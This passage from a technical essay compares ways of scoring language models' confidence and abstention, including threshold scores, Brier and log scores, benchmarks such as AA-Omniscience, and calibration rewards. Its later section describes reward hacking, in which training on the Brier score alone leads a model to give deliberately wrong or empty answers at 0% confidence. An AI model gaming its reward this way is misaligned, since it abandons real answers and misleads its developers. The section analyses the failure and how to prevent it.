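A model cannot raise its expected threshold score by deliberately misjudging its chance of being correct. Suppose the model's true probability of being correct is p, its estimate is q, and it answers whenever q is above t. Its expected score on the penalty scale is (p − t)/(1 − t) if q > t, and 0 otherwise. Setting q = p always gives the higher of these two values, so the score is proper.

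Threshold scoring isn't strictly proper, because every estimate on the same side of the threshold leads to the same score. At t = 0.75, a model with p = 0.6 should abstain, and so should a model with p = 0.01. Both score 0, although the first is much more likely to have the right answer.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this makes the task easier. With a threshold of 0.8, a system only has to determine whether its probability of being right is above 0.8. Whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't affect the decision, so a system can decide well without estimating the exact probability. This helps an organization that has settled on one threshold, because it can ignore errors in confidence that would never affect what its users see.

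A wrong decision near the threshold only slightly lowers the expected score. At t = 0.75, a model that answers when p = 0.74 loses an average of 0.04 points, compared with 2.96 when p = 0.01. The average penalty is therefore far larger for serious bluffing than for borderline mistakes, much as the Brier penalty is small for a small error in a stated probability.

Using several thresholds recovers some of the lost detail. If a model answers the museum question at 0.5 but declines it at 0.75, the evaluator learns that the model's confidence in its answer is between those two values. Each extra threshold narrows the range but requires the model to answer the questions again. The four-model experiment described above cost $2,779 in total. A stated probability would give more detail from one run, if it were reliable.

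### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current example of this approach is Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions),

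so a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. Answers that are accurate but not detailed enough also earn 0. The score runs from −100 to 100, and its threshold is 0.5.

The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 90% sure would be following the prompt sensibly but would still lose points. The benchmark therefore measures a model's default level of caution as well as its ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

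At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, getting 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right but scored about −10 because it got about 49% wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that the high rank of a model that never answers was a limitation, and suggested that a future version could deduct only half a point for each error, which would lower the threshold to one-third. Even the most cautious of the 36 models attempted 42% of the questions.

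Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with a score of 33. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so a model that declined every question would no longer be competitive.

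These two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the questions it didn't get right, so its lead comes more from knowledge than from caution. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 108 = −29. It might well abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but a test with one unstated threshold can't show whether it would.

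Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score that also gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues cite this score and consider its 50% threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, though not suitable for every situation.

### Users who want an answer

One objection is that people find it annoying when a model keeps saying "I don't know". A developer might lose customers with a model that scores well at t = 0.9 but declines to answer half of their questions.

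The scoring can account for this. Suppose an error loses 3 points and an abstention loses half a point, to reflect the user's annoyance or lost time. Putting A = −0.5 and W = −3 into the formula above gives a threshold of 2.5/4 = 0.625 instead of 0.75. The model would then give an answer that was 70% likely to be right, but would still decline the museum question. If users want a best guess every time, the evaluator can set the threshold to 0 and say so.

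Abstaining can also be useful when the model can search for the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but few hallucinations may suit systems with search tools, because they pass a question on when they would be likely to get it wrong. In such a system, the user may never see the abstention. When search is cheap and reliable, abstaining has less of a downside, which justifies a higher confidence threshold for answering.

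This reply works if someone has measured how much users dislike abstentions. Without that measurement, a threshold of 0.9 could be as arbitrary as plain accuracy, and a developer could still be right to reject that threshold for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Prompts that don't state a threshold

A harder objection to answer is that ordinary questions don't state a threshold. People who ask a chatbot when a museum opened don't add that a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt is worded like a test and keep guessing everywhere else. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated threshold are closer to real use.

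Companies can solve part of the problem by putting the threshold in the system message, so that users don't have to set it. A medical information service could require 95% confidence for every question, and a trivia app could ask for a best guess. This is practical only if the model can follow different thresholds, which the proposed tests measure.

When a user doesn't state the stakes, the model has to infer them from the question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an elevator's capacity limit, where an invented figure could do much more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. A model might estimate its chance of being right perfectly in both cases and still choose a bad threshold for the elevator question. Tests with stated thresholds can't detect this mistake because they give the model the threshold. Tests with hidden penalties that vary with the stakes could detect it, but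 someone would first have to decide how harmful each error is.

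## What each score assumes about the decision that follows

An evaluator who sets a single threshold assumes that the ratio of an error's harm to a right answer's benefit is known, and that the user can only use the answer or not. If the model reports a probability instead, each user can apply a different threshold to it, but the grader still has to turn the probability into a score. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted average over users with different thresholds. Choosing a proper score therefore also means assuming how much weight to give users with each threshold.

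### From a decision to a charge

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the result with an example in which Alice decides whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 4 points without an umbrella and 1 point with one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 points with an umbrella and none without one. The wrong choice therefore loses her 3 more points than the right one if it rains and 2 more if it stays dry, so she should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

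Dividing both losses by their total, 5, doesn't change her decision. They become 0.6 and 0.4, which are 1 − t and t for her threshold of t = 0.4. We can rewrite any choice between two actions this way, and the total measures how much is at stake.

For a language model's answer, the two actions are using it and declining it. A user with threshold t uses the answer if the stated confidence q is above t, and we charge that user as follows:

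- t for using a wrong answer
- 1 − t for declining a right answer
- 0 otherwise

In the museum question, p = 0.6. For a user with a threshold of 0.75, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for using the answer and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for declining it, so declining is better.

This is the threshold score in another form. On the scale where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the charge is the difference between the user's score and the score of someone who knew which answers were right. Declining a wrong answer has no charge, although the user still doesn't know when the museum opened. The charges therefore measure how well the confidence guides decisions about a given set of answers. (A version with rewards also gives credit for the answers themselves, which matters when the model chooses them.)

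### From one threshold to many

Now suppose the same answer goes to many users, and let w(t) be the weight on users with threshold t. If the answer is right, the users who lose are those with thresholds above q, because they declined it. If it is wrong, the users who lose are those with thresholds below q, because they used it. Adding up the charges gives

charge if right = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = 1

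charge if wrong = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q.

With a constant weight of 2, the first integral is (1 − q)² and the second is q², which gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score, because the first integral becomes the integral of 1/t, which is −ln q, and the second becomes the integral of 1/(1 − t), which is −ln(1 − q).

The weight combines how many users have a given threshold with how much each has at stake, so one user with $1,000 at stake counts as much as a thousand users with $1. If every range of thresholds has some weight, the score is strictly proper. If no user has a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, all reports in that range lead to the same decisions and get the same score. A single-threshold score is the extreme case, with all of its weight at one point. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) treats single-threshold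 scores as the basic units from which other proper scores are built.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a recent score for language models, averages the answer-or-abstain score evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, on the scale where a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). That scale divides the charges above by 1 − t, so an even average on it weights them by 1/(1 − t) instead of equally and doesn't give the Brier score. The table compares the three, with BAS written as a loss so that lower is better.

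| Score | Charge if right | Charge if wrong | Weight at t = 0.1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| BAS | 1 − q | −q − ln(1 − q) | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The log score gives most weight to users with extreme thresholds, near 0 or 1. BAS closely follows it at high thresholds but gives little weight to low ones. Schervish's result shows that the Brier score, the log score and BAS all have a basis in decisions and differ in their weights, although Wu and colleagues present BAS as having a basis that the other two lack. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, had already used the BAS formula, multiplied by two, for recognizing speakers by their voices.

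None of these weights is right for every use. Levinstein notes that someone buying fire insurance should care about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of losing the house, as the log score implies, but can ignore the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, most decisions depend on probabilities near the middle. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) recommends choosing the score according to which thresholds matter to users. Its example is a city that will cancel its fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%.

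### Two models that change places

The choice of thresholds can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models E and F each answer 100 questions and get 49 right. Model E states 95% confidence on 50 answers, 44 of them right, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of them right. Model F states 96% on 30 answers, 29 of them right, and 30% on the other 70, 20 of them right.

| | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- |
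| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.153 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.365 | 0.463 |
| Points at t = 0.5 (an error loses 1) | 38 | 28 |
| Points at t = 0.75 (an error loses 3) | 26 | 26 |
| Points at t = 0.9 (an error loses 9) | −10 | 20 |

Model E has the better Brier and log scores and earns more points at t = 0.5, but Model F leads by 30 points at t = 0.9. Model E identifies a large group of fairly reliable answers and Model F a smaller group of very reliable ones, so which model is more useful depends on how harmful an error is.

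A plot of the average charge against the threshold, which meteorologists call a Murphy curve, shows the reversal. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' version, which doubles the charges, the area under the curve is the Brier score. The height at t = 0.5 is the share of answers that were wrong with confidence above 50% or right with confidence below it (11% for Model E and 21% for Model F).

Model E's curve rises to 0.10 at a threshold of 0.10 and stays almost flat until 0.95, where it drops. Model F's curve climbs to about 0.30 at a threshold of 0.30 and then falls steadily, crossing Model E's at exactly 0.75. The curves coincide below 0.10, where users accept every answer from both models, and above 0.96, where they decline every answer. The area between the curves is about 0.060 where Model E is better and 0.008 where Model F is better, and the difference is Model E's lead in Brier score. The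 larger area lies below 0.75, so it doesn't benefit someone with a threshold of 0.9.

Model E scores poorly at the 0.9 threshold partly because it is overconfident, since only 88% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. If it stated 88% confidence for those answers, it would abstain at this threshold and score 0 instead of −10. Its Brier score would barely change, from 0.100 to 0.098. It would still trail Model F, because it cannot identify answers that are more than 90% reliable.

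Weighting the thresholds differently can also reverse the ranking. On BAS, where higher is better, Model E scores 0.298 and Model F scores 0.287. Wu and colleagues offer a version for riskier uses that multiplies the weight at each threshold t by 2t. On that version, Model F scores higher, with 0.238 to Model E's 0.206.

Sometimes the plot shows which forecast is better without anyone having to choose a score. In the solar flare comparison from earlier, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's curve was below the Korean agency's at every threshold, so the American forecast is the better choice whatever the consequences of an error.

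*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of better confidence estimates also depends on the threshold. The paper compared the probability a language model assigns to its own output with an estimate from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Its measure runs from 0 for the worst possible decisions to 1 for perfect ones, and the table shows the average over six models.

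| Task | Thresholds | Model's own probability | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | below 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Multiple-choice questions | above 2/3 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Choosing software tools | below 1/3 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Choosing software tools | above 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the improvement is at high thresholds, which suggests the models' own probabilities were too high. On tool use, most of the improvement is at low thresholds, probably because multiplying the probabilities of many pieces of text gives a very small number even for a good output. An evaluator who tested only one range of thresholds could have concluded that the classifier helped very little.

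An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter can average over that range alone. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for medical tools. The share of patients with a disease differs between hospitals, and so do the costs of errors, but doctors can often put limits on both. The tool's probabilities then need to be accurate only within the corresponding range. Models E and F tie when their charges are averaged evenly from 0.6 to 0.9. Lowering the bottom of that range favors Model E, and raising it favors Model F.

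### Certainty-based marking

Since 1994, medical students in London have chosen one of three confidence levels after answering each question, which is a compromise between one threshold and a full probability. *Confidence-Based Marking*, by the physiologist Gardner-Medwin, describes the scheme, now usually called certainty-based marking.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when p is | Expected mark at p = 0.6 |
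| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 4/5 | −0.6 |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile when p > 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 more mark or loses 4 more, so it is worthwhile when p > 4/5. The total mark is therefore the number of right answers plus two threshold scores, one at 2/3 and one at 4/5. This scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a student who is 81% sure and one who is 99% sure should both choose level 3.

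If Models E and F followed these rules, they would tie at 101 marks. Each would get 49 marks for its right answers. Model E would lead by 5 at the 2/3 threshold, and Model F by 5 at the 4/5 threshold.

Gardner-Medwin describes a similar-looking scheme with different penalties, which gives 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and deducts the same number for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected mark is the level multiplied by 2p − 1, so students should always choose level 3 or leave the question blank. Students who honestly reported moderate confidence would score lower on average than classmates who used this strategy.

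The proper version worked well in exams. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports its use in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. In an earlier group of six exams, it measured ability more consistently than the percentage of right answers did, reducing chance variation from 14.6% to 8.1% of the variation between students. For most students, the share of right answers at each certainty level fell inside the intended range, although they rarely thought about their choices as explicit probabilities.

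These students had practiced the scheme extensively, so we can't infer from the result how an untrained language model would do. But the scheme is easy to adapt. For questions with more than two options, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which move the thresholds to 1/2 and 3/4. An evaluator could choose levels to match the decisions that a model's users make, and would learn more from each answer than with a single threshold. The online teaching platform Moodle already has software that grades quizzes with the London marks, as described in *Using certainty-based marking*.

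### How many questions a threshold test needs

A threshold test can need a surprisingly large number of questions when the threshold is close to the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gives n answers that each have probability p of being right, and the evaluator wants to know whether answering beats abstaining at threshold t. On the scale where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, the average gain from answering is p − t. A right answer always scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one, so the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)), and the standard error of the average is √(p(1 − p)/n). The gain or loss is twice its standard error when

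n = 4p(1 − p)/(p − t)².

| Threshold t | Probability of being right p | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 76 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 736 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 796 |

The formula gives the same number on any threshold-scoring scale, because changing the scale multiplies the gain and its standard error by the same factor.

These figures are minimums. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.9, we would expect about 4 errors in 76 answers, and the break-even number is between 7 and 8, so about four more errors would reverse the verdict. The evaluator would need about 150 answers for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The 76 answers must also have a similar probability of being right. If a fifth of a model's answers are that reliable, collecting 76 of them requires a test of about 380 questions.

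At t = 0.9, Model F leads Model E by 30 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 25 if the two models make errors independently. The lead on the Brier score is only a little more secure, at about 1.6 standard errors. Neither lead would justify choosing a model from 100 questions.

The hardest cases to test often matter least, because mistakes near the threshold lose few points. When p = 0.92 and t = 0.9, the average loss is 0.02 points per question on this scale. A company that handles millions of questions might still care about that loss, but it could also collect the 736 answers needed for the test.

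*Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies an idealized learner that has to work out a rule from examples, when a perfect rule exists. In the worst case, the option to abstain reduces the learner's shortfall from a perfect score by at most half at t = 0.75 and by at most four-fifths at t = 0.9. Abstaining can therefore make up for some missing training data, especially at strict thresholds, but not all of it.

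### Users who ignore the number

Schervish's average assumes that users compare the stated confidence with their own thresholds. A user who accepts every answer has an effective threshold of 0, however harmful errors are. For that user, models E and F are equally bad, each giving 49 right answers and 51 wrong ones. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, accepting every answer scores 49 − 153 = −104. If the models withheld their low-confidence answers, each would score 26. A good Brier score therefore doesn't help such users unless something else acts on the probabilities.

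Software can do this with an external threshold, a rule outside the model that releases an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds t. The user sees either an answer or a refusal, as in threshold scoring, but the model only has to supply the probability. But the company has to choose t, so a Brier score that covers every threshold no longer describes what its users experience.

A display threshold can also give forecasters a reason to change the probabilities. Loveday and colleagues, at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, report that in most of tropical Australia in summer, forecasters raise the probability of a thunderstorm to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. The raised probability can then conflict with the Bureau's own thunderstorm outlook for emergency services. Changing the icon rule would have the same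 effect for the public without altering the probability.

### More than two actions

Many users can do something other than accept or discard an answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 9, so that with only two options the threshold is 0.9. Now add the option of checking a source, which costs 0.2 points and always reveals whether the answer is right. The expected scores are

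- use the answer at once: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9
- check it first: p − 0.2
- discard it: 0

Checking beats discarding when p is above 0.2, and using the answer at once beats checking when p is above about 0.978, so the original threshold of 0.9 no longer marks a change in what the user should do. For the museum question, checking has an expected score of 0.4. If the model had abstained because 60% is below the 90% threshold, the user would have had no date to check and would have scored 0.

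This is a serious weakness of grading at one threshold, because checking an answer often takes little effort. A proper score handles the extra option more naturally because, as Brümmer and Doddington explain, a decision with more actions has more thresholds, and a weighted average can include them all. In this example, the weights are 1 at a threshold of 0.2 and 9 at 0.978. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, which matches these weights poorly, but a user who sees an accurate probability can still choose the best action.

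If there is a third option besides answering and abstaining, such as checking a source, differences between probabilities on the same side of a threshold can matter too. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two estimates of the same probability. For estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas give results from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. Someone deciding whether to check a source might still need to know which result was right.

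A single probability also doesn't show how likely each alternative is. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis that a model gives 60% may want to know the next most likely disease, which depends on how the other 40% is divided.

### Costs that differ by question

Some errors do more harm than others. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a wrong date for a museum is usually a nuisance. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each of 15,000 questions its own error penalty. Language models judged the questions four at a time, picking the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Lei and colleagues combined these choices into a penalty L for each question and compared some of the results with human judgments.

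Half of the questions have an answer, and the other half should be refused, for example because they rest on a false premise. A right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses L points. Refusing a question that has an answer loses 2 points, to reflect the burden of getting help elsewhere. For questions with an answer, the confidence threshold for answering is therefore (L − 2)/(L + 1), which is 0.25 when L = 3, 0.7 when L = 9 and about 0.96 when L = 75.

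Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions, 75%, but scored only 0.730 on the benchmark's overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and had the highest overall score, 0.823. Gemini also refused 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That alone would give it a large advantage even if every error had the same penalty, so its higher score doesn't show that it was better at adjusting its caution to the stakes.

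The penalties are also hard to interpret. Comparing questions can show that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date, but not whether it is 10 or 1,000 times worse, and the threshold depends on how much worse it is. With a single penalty per question, a dose that is slightly too high gets the same penalty as one that is ten times too high.

Stakes that vary between questions are a problem for the Brier score as well. Users can apply a stricter threshold to the drug question, but an ordinary average of Brier scores counts it no more than the museum question. The evaluator can multiply each question's Brier score by its stakes, and the result is still proper if the multipliers don't depend on the model's reply. Levinstein makes the same point about beliefs in general, arguing that an error about tomorrow's rain should count for more than one about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains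 of sand, because we are far more likely to act on the belief about rain. Someone has to estimate the stakes under either scoring method. If the model states probabilities, the evaluator can do this after the test and revise the estimates later. Under threshold scoring, the model would have to take the test again after a revision, because it chose whether to answer under the old threshold.

### Facts that would settle the choice

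A company with one well-defined use can often work out its threshold from a few costs. Suppose a customer support service spends $30 to correct a wrong answer and $6 to pass a question to an employee, while a right answer costs nothing. Passing a question on costs a fifth as much as an error, so by Chow's rule the threshold is 0.8. On the 100 questions above, Model E would make 6 errors and pass on 50 questions, costing $480. Model F would make 1 error and pass on 70, costing $450. Model F is the better choice for this company despite its worse Brier score.

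The company may not need exact figures. Model E would be cheaper if passing on a question cost $9 ($630 against $660), while Model F would be cheaper if it cost $3 ($240 against $330). The two models' total costs are equal at $7.50, so a company that knew only that passing cost between $3 and $7 could choose Model F, if a larger test confirmed these error rates.

A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies would need to know how their thresholds vary and how much each company has at stake. If nearly all important uses had thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95, 85% of the Brier score's weight would be on thresholds that hardly mattered, and an average over just the 0.8 to 0.95 range would be more informative. If the uses ranged from quiz games to medical advice, a score at any one threshold would mislead most customers.

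The developer should also find out how people use the stated confidence. It could show users answers with different confidence levels and record which ones they use, check or ignore. If users accepted answers given with 60% confidence as readily as those given with 95%, showing the number would do little to protect them, and the product would need its own threshold.

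## When the model picks the answer it is scored on

A proper score can reward a language model for giving a worse answer, because the model chooses the answer it rates. The usual argument for proper scores assumes that the forecaster has no control over the event, as when a weather forecaster states a 60% chance of rain. A model that states a 60% chance of being right could have chosen a different answer, with a different chance of being right.

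### Why the Brier score alone rewards wrong answers

Training methods use rewards, where higher is better, so the Brier score needs a minus sign. A right answer earns −(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the best possible reward is 0.

In the museum question, the model's best answer has p = 0.6. The honest reply "1931, 60%" scores −0.24 on average, while "the year 3000, 0%" scores exactly 0. The second reply is a deliberate error, a wrong answer that the model gives on purpose, with low stated confidence, to get a better score. The model can do this without knowing when the museum opened, because it is easy to think of an answer that is certainly wrong. A deliberate error scores higher than an honest answer whenever p is below 1, and even at p = 0.95 the honest reply averages about −0.05.

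The Brier score is still proper here, because the expected score for any given answer is highest when the model reports its honest confidence. For the year 3000, 0% is an honest confidence. But an honest reply has an expected score of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right, and this is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. If 1932 has a 10% chance of being right, "1932, 10%" has an expected score of −0.09, which is also higher than the better answer's.

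This matters more in training than in evaluation. A model that has never trained on the Brier score has no particular reason to answer wrongly on purpose in a test, and an evaluator who also reports accuracy would notice if it did. But reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of whatever earned a high reward, so the model can learn this strategy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned it a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

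One way to prevent this is to leave the answer out of the training. When Damani and colleagues applied the reward only to the part of the reply that assesses and states the confidence, accuracy was 62%, close to the original 63%. But this reward doesn't improve the answers.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' main proposal is to add 1 point for a right answer:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

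where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one still earns −q². The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

This formula is enough to prove that the reward works. The second term is zero only when q = p, so for any answer the honest report is best. An honest report gives an expected reward of p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Reporting a different confidence can't make up for choosing a worse answer, because it only lowers the expected reward further.

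For the museum question, "1931, 60%" now earns 0.36 on average, "1932, 10%" earns 0.01 and "the year 3000, 0%" earns 0.

Evaluators can use the same formula to compare models. An earlier section described a model that is right only 10% of the time but has a better Brier score than Model B. Subtracting each model's Brier score from its accuracy ranks Model B higher, at 0.45 to the other model's 0.01.

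Because p² is never negative, a model trained on this reward should attempt every question. Answering "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the grader counts it as wrong. On a hard question, the model should therefore give its best guess with low confidence, and the user or an external threshold has to decide whether to discard it. But the incentive to guess is very weak. At p = 0.1, a guess with honestly stated confidence earns only 0.01 more than giving up, compared with 0.1 more under plain accuracy.

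### Why the same bonus doesn't rescue the log score

If we subtract the log score from correctness instead, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The expected reward for an honest reply is

p − [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The part in brackets is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. At p = 0.6 the entropy is 0.673, which is more than p, so an honest answer scores −0.073 and a deliberately wrong one scores 0. The honest answer scores higher only when p is above about 0.65.

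Giving the Brier score too much weight causes the same problem. If k is the weight, an honest reply earns

p − kp(1 − p),

which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. The table shows the expected reward for an honest reply under three rewards. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0 in every column, so a negative number means that the model would do better by giving up.

| p | Correctness − Brier score | Correctness − 2 × Brier score | Correctness − log score |
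| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A Brier weight k above 1 therefore sets a hidden confidence threshold. With k = 2 the model should give up when p is below 0.5, and with k = 4 it should give up when p is below 0.75, the same threshold as a 3-point error penalty. A developer might raise the weight only to improve calibration, without realizing that this also changes which questions the model should give up on.

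For the Brier score, the developer can fix this by making the bonus for a right answer at least as large as k. Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus is enough for the log score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. A large bonus still makes the problem small. With a bonus of 5 points, deliberate errors raise the expected score only when p is below about 2%. Limiting the confidence a model can state, as Savage suggested for other reasons, can remove the problem entirely if the bonus is large enough for those limits.

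### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed this way

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and the best available answer. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). For smooth rewards, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

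- f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q), for some function w(q) that is never negative
- f(0) ≥ g(0), taking each value as the limit when q approaches 0

The function w is the same weight on users with different thresholds that appeared in the previous section.

The first condition makes honesty the best policy. The expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), and its slope as q changes is

p(1 − q)w(q) − (1 − p)q w(q) = (p − q)w(q).

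The reward therefore never falls as q rises toward p, and never rises after q passes p.

The second condition concerns the choice of answer. An honest reply earns V(p) = pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), whose slope is

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p)] = f(p) − g(p).

The first condition makes the part in brackets zero. Since f never falls and g never rises, f stays at or above g everywhere if it starts at or above g. In that case, a better answer never lowers the expected reward. If w is positive everywhere, only the honest report maximizes the expected reward, and a better answer always raises it.

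Honesty thus depends only on the slopes of f and g, so adding a constant to f leaves the best report unchanged. But it can completely change which answer is worth giving, because that choice depends on f(0) and g(0). The Brier score alone fails because f(0) = −1 is less than g(0) = 0. A bonus of 1 for correct answers raises f(0) to 0, which is just enough. For the log score, f(0) is minus infinity, so no finite bonus is enough.

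A developer might want a model to abstain on questions it will probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a probability s, then subtracting f(s) from the reward for right answers and g(s) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe s as the confidence below which abstaining is better than answering. But if the grader treats an abstention as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the break-even point is higher than s. If the original reward is correctness minus the Brier score, and the model has probability p of being right, then answering with honest confidence has an expected reward of (p − s)² after the subtraction, while abstaining earns s². Answering is therefore better only when p > 2s, so a threshold of 0.5 requires s = 0.25.

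### Averaging threshold scores gives the same reward

Threshold scoring leads to Damani and colleagues' reward by a different route. Take the scale on which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose the model states its confidence q once, and a rule then answers for it at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above q. Averaging the score evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

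right: ∫ 1 dt from 0 to q, plus ∫ t dt from q to 1 = q + (1 − q²)/2

wrong: ∫ 0 dt from 0 to q, plus ∫ t dt from q to 1 = (1 − q²)/2.

Both results fit a single formula:

½ + ½[correctness − (q − correctness)²].

The part in brackets is correctness minus the Brier score. Halving the reward and adding a constant doesn't change which reply gets the highest reward, so training on either version gives the model the same incentives.

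*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derived this reward from threshold scoring. Training with randomly chosen thresholds was unstable, so the researchers had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds instead.

An even average on the error-penalty scale gives BAS instead, as the previous section explained. Written as a reward, BAS is

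right: f(q) = ∫ 1 dt from 0 to q = q

wrong: g(q) = −∫ t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = q + ln(1 − q).

Like the log score, BAS has no limit on the penalty for a confident error. But f and g both start at 0, so a model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An honest reply to the museum question earns 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.23.

Tan and colleagues prove that the connection is general. A reward meets both conditions if it is a weighted average of threshold scores, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant added to f and a constant added to g, where the constant for f is at least as large as the one for g. Every smooth reward that meets both conditions has this form. Plain accuracy is the special case that puts no weight on any threshold and adds 1 for a right answer.

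Threshold scoring therefore includes an incentive to be right that a proper score alone lacks. The difference comes from how each treats declined answers. The penalties in the previous section applied when a model declined a right answer but not when it declined a wrong one, so a model could avoid them by making sure its declined answers were wrong. A threshold score gives every abstention the same points, whatever the withheld answer would have been, so the model gains nothing by making that answer worse.

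A single threshold provides this incentive for only some increases in p. At t = 0.75, for example, a model gains nothing by raising p from 0.1 to 0.6. Averaging the score over all thresholds rewards every increase.

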